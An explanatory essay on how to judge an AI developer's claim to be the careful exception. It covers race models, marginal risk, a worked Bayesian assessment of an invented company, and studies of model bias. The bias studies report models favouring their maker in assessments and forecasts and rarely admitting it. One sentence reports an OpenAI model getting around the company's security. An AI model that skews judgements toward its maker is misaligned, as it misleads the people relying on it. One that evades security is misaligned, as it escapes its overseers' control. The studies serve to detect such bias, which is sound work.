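Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, explained in a 2025 essay why he was joining Anthropic. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would cause this or play an important part in it. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try.

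Carlsmith still judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, and he thought the industry would be worse without it. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, publish what it finds, set an example for other companies and argue for regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweighed its contribution to the race.

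He had doubts about that comparison, because it depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He was also wary of any argument for Anthropic that depended on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thought there might come a time when the company should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

Carlsmith didn't think that benefits such as new medicines could justify the current risk of building superintelligence. He thought the only workable justification was that someone else might build it anyway, so his case fails if that premise is false. Amodei also counts the benefits, so his case would only be weaker without that premise.

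Carlsmith separated the company's effect from his own. A safety researcher can do good at a company that does harm overall, provided her work does more good than her presence does harm by strengthening the company. A job applicant can therefore accept an offer without deciding whether the company does more good than harm, but this gives a regulator no reassurance about the company.

### How much risk can a careful newcomer remove?

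Suppose, with invented figures, that the existing developers together carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. A newcomer takes over a third of the frontier work and does it at half the risk. The total becomes

2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 5% = 8.3%

But an extra competitor may make everyone hurry, including the newcomer. If that raises everybody's risk by 20%, the total is back at 10%, and the newcomer's entry has not reduced it.

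| Newcomer's share of the work | Its risk compared with rivals' | Total risk if nobody hurries | Rise in everyone's risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | A tenth | 7.0% | 43% |
| A third | Half | 8.3% | 20% |
| A third | Nine tenths | 9.7% | 3% |
| A seventh | Half | 9.3% | 8% |

If a developer is only slightly more careful than its rivals, speeding them up even a little can outweigh the benefit of its extra care. Ranking first in a safety index therefore isn't enough to support the net-effect claim. An evaluator also needs to know how much more careful the developer is.

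In all four rows, the newcomer's work replaces work its rivals would have done. If the rivals instead carry on as before, their risk stays at 10% and the newcomer adds about 1.7 points, bringing the total to about 11.7% even if nobody hurries. Between these extremes, a newcomer that is half as risky as its rivals has to take at least half of its work from them to avoid raising the total risk, and one that is nine tenths as risky has to take at least nine tenths.

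It is hard to measure how much of its rivals' work an AI company displaces. A researcher who joins Anthropic can't also work at OpenAI, so hiring displaces some. But a rival that loses a customer still has its computers and can use them to train its next model. It loses capacity only if lower sales leave it with less money to spend later.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors could affect safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

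A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals, which ranges from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival winning is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team trims its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the chance that its AI causes a disaster, but this matters only if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The cost is therefore *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the cost equals the gain, which happens at

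*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. As more teams join, each is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own corner-cutting, but edging ahead remains as rewarding as before.

Adding teams also increases the danger if every team knows every other team's ability. If each team knows only its own, adding teams can increase the danger or, when skill matters much more than haste, reduce it. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when *μ* is 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% when *μ* is 5. At the higher *μ*, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

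Nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also gives every team the same preferences, which leaves out the kind of company that claims to be the exception. A simple extension starts with two ordinary teams, with *μ* and *e* at 1 and no knowledge of abilities, so that each runs a 50% risk. It then adds the exception, a third team that is no more able than the others but refuses to run a risk above 25%.

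If the two rivals don't react, the careful team wins only 14% of the time because its precautions slow it down, and the total risk falls from 50% to 46.5%. If the rivals react to the new competition as the original model assumes, each raises its own risk to about 56%, and the total rises from 50% to 52%.

A careful newcomer would do better if it were unusually good at building AI, since it could then win without cutting corners. It could also help by reducing enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams to do this. In the original model, three teams with enmity at 0.5 run a 33% risk, compared with 50% for two teams with enmity at 1. A newcomer that reduced enmity by that much would have justified its entry.

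### When every founder makes the same argument

Five founders might each consider entering a field that carries a 10% risk. Each expects to take a third of the frontier at half the usual risk, and to raise everyone's risk by 5% through added competition. On those estimates, entering would lower the total risk to about 8.8%, so all five enter. But they can't all have a third of the frontier. If they also turn out to be no more careful than anyone else, their entry raises the total to about 12.8%. In that case, each founder's arithmetic was correct, but they overestimated how careful they would be.

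OpenAI's founders made this argument about Google, and Anthropic's founders made it about the leading developers, which by then included OpenAI. An evaluator who hears it from a new company should ask what would happen if every company that believed the argument acted on it.

Carlsmith considered a more formal version of this objection, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma: each developer gains by competing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. One response is to follow the rule you would want everybody to follow. Carlsmith answered that this works only if the others might follow it too, and some developers had indicated that they would go ahead regardless. In February 2026, Karnofsky denied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the race was a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an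 opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The competitors have since sounded more willing to hold back. Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called for a slowdown in September (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Such statements are easy to make, and although OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, it did so only after one of them had got around the company's security. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move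 to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls the agreement between the major labs rare and notes that other forces are still pushing for speed. Still, it is harder to say now than in February that rivals will press ahead whatever anyone else does.

### Staying careful while keeping up

Taking part means raising billions of dollars, and investors who provide that much want the company to keep up with its rivals. A developer that slows down too often may lose its place at the frontier and the influence that was supposed to justify taking part. The companies that remain could behave much alike, even if their founders were very different.

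In a related point, one reader replied to Karnofsky that "cautious" describes what a developer does compared with others, so a company that matches a reckless rival's speed is no longer the cautious one. In the first example above, a newcomer that starts at half its rivals' risk can offset a 20% rise in everyone's risk. If it drifts up to nine tenths of their risk, it can offset only a 3% rise, but the competition it added remains.

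Anthropic's history gives this objection some support. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release, says Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". It adds that this was never a firm public promise. By September 2026, Karpf was describing Anthropic as winning the race. Amodei admits there is a tension. He writes that the leading company has the most power to pull others upward, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

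The objection goes too far if it implies that a frontier company has no freedom. Customers want reliable AI, so some safety work pays for itself. Anthropic was also able to postpone its next model by six weeks and move more than 100 staff to safety, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race can propose a draw most credibly, since nobody can dismiss the proposal as a loser's complaint. On that view, Amodei's call for a slowdown carried more weight because Anthropic was ahead. Karpf draws a different lesson from Anthropic's lead and doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

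### Do rivals copy good practice?

Amodei describes one way a careful company can change others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is well placed to see this happen, but he also has a motive to notice the successes. A journalist could check by asking the recruits or by comparing when companies adopted the practice.

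Safety frameworks are the best documented example. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and says the idea became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because most of those companies published theirs to meet a deadline governments set at the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the summit, so their frameworks are better evidence that rivals copied Anthropic.

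A careful company's example may influence rivals more through law than through imitation. Karnofsky finds that lawmakers are far more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried. He believes Anthropic's policy led it to build stronger defences against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) than it otherwise would have. If one company shows that such a defence is affordable, rivals can no longer use cost as an excuse, and regulators can use the defence as a standard. Anthropic also agreed in September to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and the White House later advocated similar steps across the industry.

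Companies can copy a weakened commitment just as easily. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, GovAI worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports Anthropic had introduced. By July, four leading developers had weakened such promises. Some had begun before Anthropic's rewrite, so it can't have caused all of these changes, but it will have made the change less embarrassing for the rest.

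### Would someone build it anyway?

Somebody will probably build very powerful AI anyway, but a developer that makes it arrive sooner has still changed something important. Amodei himself writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a developer whose competition takes away a year has done serious harm. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then, but this excuses only the early acceleration.

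Amodei still thinks a full stop is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland disagrees and wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. Nobody has offered China such a slowdown, so neither Amodei nor Lifland can prove the other wrong.

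Developers also influence whether AI development can be paused. If the head of a leading company tells governments that a pause is impossible, a pause becomes a little less likely, as another of Karnofsky's readers complained. Karpf writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. The premise that AI will be built anyway is strongest for a small newcomer whose rivals are already well funded, and weaker for a leading company that presidents listen to.

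Nobody can rerun history without Anthropic, but evidence can still bear on each premise.

| Premise | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Someone will build it anyway | How rivals and governments respond to concrete offers to slow down together |
| The developer replaces worse ones | Where its staff, customers and investors would have gone instead |
| It improves laws and rivals | Whether rivals adopt a practice soon after it does, with no deadline or law to explain the change |
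| The benefits outweigh the added competition | Whether rivals bring launches forward or shorten their tests after its releases |

An evaluator could collect much of this from hiring records, launch dates and testing schedules. The hardest part to test is what would have happened if a leading developer had spent the same effort on stopping the race.

### Marginal risk

A developer that can't show its models are safe can argue that their marginal risk, the danger they add to what its rivals already create, is small. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling these risks unavoidable means assuming that someone will build dangerous AI anyway.

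Suppose a terrorist group tries five companies' models and has an independent 50% chance of getting past each one's safeguards. The group has a 97% chance of getting help from at least one. If one company withdrew its model, the chance would still be 94%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that it adds only three percentage points to the risk, even though the group will almost certainly get help. If all five companies cut their safeguards' failure rate to 5%, the group's chance would drop to 23%, but no company can achieve that alone.

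Anthropic cites this problem as its reason for no longer promising to pause on its own. The problem is a good reason for a law that binds all five companies, but not for calling any of them responsible.

Marginal risk can also stay small while the total climbs. If the total risk is 2% and ten companies in turn release models that each add one percentage point, the total reaches 12%. Each company still measures only one point of added risk, because its baseline includes the earlier releases.

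GovAI points out that a company with an escape clause of this kind has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. It promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its contribution is limited. If it judges the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must also compare their safeguards with its own and report what it has done to encourage regulation.

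A regulator needs to know the marginal risk to judge how much difference stopping one company would make, and the total risk to judge whether the public should accept what all the companies are doing.

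## How can an evaluator combine the evidence into one judgment?

An evaluator has to turn a base rate, a company's statements and a few facts about its conduct into one estimate. The example below is a complete assessment of Larch, an invented AI developer that calls itself the careful exception in its industry. All the figures for Larch are illustrative.

### Fixing the question

The evaluator first picks a checkable outcome. Larch has promised to publish its safety tests on the day it releases a model, to give outside testers three weeks with each major model before release, and to hold back any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its safeguards pass an outside test. The evaluator then estimates the chance that Larch keeps all of these commitments from 2027 through 2029, including at least one that comes to require a sacrifice.

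She also writes down how she will decide unclear cases. A commitment counts as hard to keep if keeping it delays a major launch by a month or loses Larch 5% of a year's revenue. Loosening a commitment before it comes due counts as breaking it. If no commitment becomes hard to keep within three years, she cancels the forecast and counts Larch as untested.

### The calculation

She takes starting rates from three reference classes: 10% for firms in hazardous industries that promised self-restraint, 25% for developers founded on safety grounds, and 50% for signatories of AI safety pledges. Then she asks how often she would see the evidence she has about Larch in developers that will keep their commitments and in those that won't.

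| Evidence about Larch | Keepers | Breakers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says it is more careful than its rivals | 96% | 80% | 1.2 |
| It loosened an earlier commitment when it came due | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| It refused a $300 million contract that required it to remove safeguards | 60% | 20% | 3 |

The ratios multiply to 1.8. A starting rate of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.6, which is a probability of 0.6/1.6, or about 38%. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation with the ratio for the refusal halved to 1.5.

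| Starting rate | Estimate | Estimate if the refusal counts for half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 9% |
| 25% | 38% | 23% |
| 50% | 64% | 47% |

If that ratio were halved, Larch's record would count slightly against it instead of in its favour. The lower figure would be easy to justify. If Larch's engineers had threatened to resign over the contract, perhaps 40% of breakers would also have refused it, and the ratio would be 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5.

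Halving either of the other ratios would have the same effect on the product, but the claim's ratio is unlikely to be off by that much. A sceptic might set it to 1, which lowers the middle estimate from 38% to 33%. The refusal's ratio is harder to estimate because few developers have faced such a choice. The starting rate matters even more, since raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine. An evaluator should therefore spend most of their time on past cases, some on the refusal and almost none on the mission statement.

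### Counting the same thing twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds information that the others don't contain. Suppose Larch announces its refusal in a press release, a newspaper repeats the announcement, and a safety index raises Larch's grade because of the newspaper story. An evaluator who multiplies by 3 for each of them will raise the middle estimate to 84%. But Larch refused only one contract, so the estimate should still be 38%. She can check for overlap by imagining that the press release was false. If the story and the grade would then be worthless too, all three count as one piece of evidence.

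Some pieces of evidence overlap only partly. If Larch refuses a second contract from the same customer, the evaluator should ask how likely keepers and breakers each were to do that, given the first refusal. Most companies that had taken a public stand would repeat it. If 95% of keepers and 85% of breakers would, the second refusal has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

The base rate may also already reflect the evidence. If every company in a reference class had loosened an earlier commitment, the class's success rate would already account for that, and multiplying by 0.5 would penalise Larch twice for the same thing.

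### Adjusting in one direction

Larch's oversight board and its founders' research may deserve some weight in its favor. The evaluator should look just as hard for ways Larch is worse placed than others in its class, such as larger debts or a closer race with rivals.

The evaluator can check her estimates by averaging them across several companies in the same class, because her upward and downward adjustments should roughly cancel out. If 25% of a class keep their commitments, her estimates for 20 typical members should average about 25%. If they average 45%, she is predicting that nine will keep their commitments when the base rate is five in 20, and she has probably been adjusting mostly upwards.

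Even if Larch ranked first in a safety index, the evaluator would need to estimate separately whether its care is enough. Suppose she thinks the three commitments, if kept, would have a 40% chance of holding the risk to an acceptable level. If that chance doesn't depend on whether Larch keeps them, the probability that it keeps them and they are enough is 0.375 × 0.4, or 15%.

### Asking more of companies one dislikes

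Suppose two developers have exactly Larch's record, but the evaluator admires one and dislikes the other. She reads the admired company's loosened commitment as a sensible correction, with a ratio of 0.9, and the disliked company's as a betrayal, with a ratio of 0.3. Starting from 25%, the first company gets 52% and the second 26%. She may have good reasons to distrust the second company, but she should count them once, as separate evidence, rather than let them make her read every other fact about it more harshly.

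Evaluators can also apply uneven scrutiny by stopping too soon when they like a result. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in AI models. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would get a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side without a donation. Claude Opus 4.8's final answer fell on the donation side 92% of the time when its first estimate was on that side, and 48% of the time when it wasn't. A person who double-checks only unwelcome results will also drift toward the answers they want.

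One remedy is for the evaluator to set the ratios before knowing which company they apply to. A colleague can describe the loosened commitment without naming the developer, and the evaluator can then decide how much weight to give such a change.

### A low estimate is not an accusation

An estimate of 38% means that Larch will probably break a commitment, not that it is lying. The evaluator would have estimated 25% from Larch's class alone, without learning anything about its founders' honesty. The 62% chance of a broken commitment includes cases where the company changes owner, a rival launches by surprise or a promise turns out to be impossible to keep. To accuse Larch of bad faith, she would need different evidence, such as internal messages showing that it never meant to comply.

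### Evaluators with something to gain

Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest inside AI developers, which must decide whether their own systems are too risky to release while competing on speed. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a review or approve a model early. Many others have conflicts too. Investors and employees who own shares want the price to rise. Rivals gain customers and recruits when a competitor is embarrassed. A grant-maker that has spent years supporting a developer's strategy may not want to learn that the strategy failed.

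An evaluator can still use what these people tell her. Suppose 90% of shareholders would praise a careful company's safety work and 75% would praise a careless one's. A shareholder's praise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it should only slightly raise her estimate that the company is careful. A shareholder's criticism has a ratio of 10% to 25%, or 0.4, so it should lower her estimate much more. A rival's praise, by contrast, is more informative than its criticism. With either of them, she is better off asking for facts she can check than for an overall opinion.

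Before she starts, the evaluator should apply the same test to herself by writing down what she would gain or lose from each answer. For example, a job applicant who has already told her friends about the offer has a motive to conclude that the company is careful.

### Asking an AI model

Many evaluators will ask an AI model to read the documents, and the model may come from the company they are judging. Several recent studies have tested whether that affects the model's assessment.

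The most direct test is Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026). They registered their method in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers adjusted for some stories being worse than others and some models being more favourable to all companies. On their scale, 0 means that a company's models treat it like any other company, and 1 would mean that they are entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to the rest.

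| Company | Partiality of its models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from four of the seven companies therefore judged their own maker more leniently. At each of those companies, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. That may be progress, but newer models may also be better at detecting when they are being tested. The study can't show whether the companies intended the bias.

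Betley and colleagues found that the bias can affect numerical forecasts. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 points lower when that company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Two GPT models showed no overall bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a 1.2-point bias against Google.

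A model might have taken the question to be about the named company's own prospects, which would excuse some of the gap. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a second test, where the company's name was only a tag on somebody's social media post and the question was about the whole industry. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in the investment test, but it rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results may make Claude look worse than its rivals. (One of the study's funders, Coefficient Giving, gets much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, so any pressure from that direction would have favoured a kinder result.)

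Studies of looser kinds of favouritism have conflicting results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and on average each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), four capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked their own work down. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while two smaller models favoured them more. These results don't contradict the findings about companies, because a model can rate its own writing fairly and still give answers that favour its maker's reputation.

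How people reach the model also matters. *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter's report of its own experiments, describes asking coding agents to choose an AI model as a judge for tasks such as certifying an election. Even when the instructions recommended a competitor, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Claude 92% of the time inside Anthropic's coding product and 7% of the time through the plain API. The same agents showed no meaningful bias when they graded code labelled as their own company's.

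### Getting a fairer answer from a model

Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably remove its bias toward itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told older models that they were either themselves or a competitor, and found that the models mostly preferred whichever identity they had been given. GPT-4o, for example, rated a medical chatbot as safer when the chatbot ran on the model GPT-4o had been told it was. Across the practical tests, answers favoured the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Adding an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" lowered this only to 64.9%.

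Hiding the names works better than just asking for a fair assessment. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the best of four answers, all written by one model but labelled with different models' names. Both agents favoured some names over others. Asking them in general terms to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to open only the questions and answers removed it in both.

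An evaluator can't easily hide which company wrote a well-known safety policy, but she can give the model the same facts under another developer's name and see whether its answer changes. She can also follow Finke and Casper's advice to use models from more than one company, or none. She is safest if she has a model find the relevant passages and judges them herself.

Reviews by a developer's own model deserve similar caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of how well the model behaves. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it isn't an independent opinion. Even a small lean can matter if the decision is close. A lean of 6.5 points would raise Larch's 38% to about 44%.

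### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 38% is high enough depends on what the evaluator will do with it. If trusting Larch brings a gain *G* when it keeps its commitments and a loss *L* when it doesn't, trusting it pays on average when the probability is above

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

Suppose a publisher is thinking of buying Larch's writing software. If Larch keeps its commitments, the publisher will be $200,000 better off than with another supplier. If Larch breaks them, the publisher will have to switch and will end up $100,000 worse off. The threshold is 100/300, or 33%, so an estimate of 38% justifies buying.

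A regulator is considering whether to exempt Larch from safety inspections. The exemption would save $5 million in total, but if Larch broke its commitments with nobody watching, the expected harm would be $200 million. The exemption is therefore justified only if the probability that Larch would keep its commitments unwatched is above 200/205, or about 98%. The estimate of 38% is far below that threshold, and so is the most favourable estimate of 64%.

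The publisher therefore has to care about details that the regulator can ignore. If the refusal has a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the estimate drops to 23% and the publisher shouldn't buy. The regulator needs an estimate of 98%, which would take a combined ratio of 120 from a starting rate of 25%. The evidence about Larch has a combined ratio of 1.8, so the regulator's decision is the same with either value for the refusal.

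The publisher and the regulator can also change the stakes. If the publisher negotiates a contract that it can leave cheaply, its possible loss falls to $30,000 and the threshold falls to 13%, so it can buy even if the estimate is only 23%. The regulator could inspect Larch less often but without warning, which saves some money and gives Larch a reason to keep its commitments. If the possible loss is an irreversible catastrophe, the threshold is so close to 100% that a company's record of keeping promises could hardly ever meet it, so the regulator needs evidence about the safeguards themselves.

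### Keeping a record

The evaluator should write down her estimate with its date, the rules for deciding the outcome, and each ratio she used. In 2030 she will probably remember her estimate as closer to what Larch did than it was. If something changes before then, she should add a new dated estimate and keep the old one.

The evaluator will learn little from one result, since events with a 38% chance happen often. But if she gives each of 20 developers a 38% chance of keeping its commitments and only two do, she has very likely been too generous. If her estimates were right and the cases were independent, two or fewer would succeed less than 1% of the time.

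There aren't 20 frontier developers, and three years is a long wait, so she also needs smaller questions that resolve sooner. She could forecast whether each of the six companies in the White House agreement will have hired an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, or whether in mid-2027 Anthropic will still wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. These questions test the same judgement, though success at predicting whether companies will keep easy promises may not carry over to hard ones.

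She can use the recorded ratios to check which part of her reasoning was wrong. Suppose she eventually has results for 12 developers, and four of the five keepers had made a costly refusal, compared with three of the seven breakers. Those rates are 80% and 43%, a ratio of about 1.9, so her figure of 3 was probably too high. Twelve cases are too few to give a precise ratio, but they are better evidence than her initial guess.

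She can also check whether her adjustments improve her forecasts. She scores each forecast by squaring the difference between her probability and the result, which is 1 if the developer kept its commitments and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Her 38% forecast for Larch scores about 0.38 if Larch succeeds and 0.14 if it fails. She then scores the same forecasts using the base rate for every developer. If the base rate does better over a few dozen forecasts, her adjustments for individual companies have made her predictions worse, and she should adjust less.
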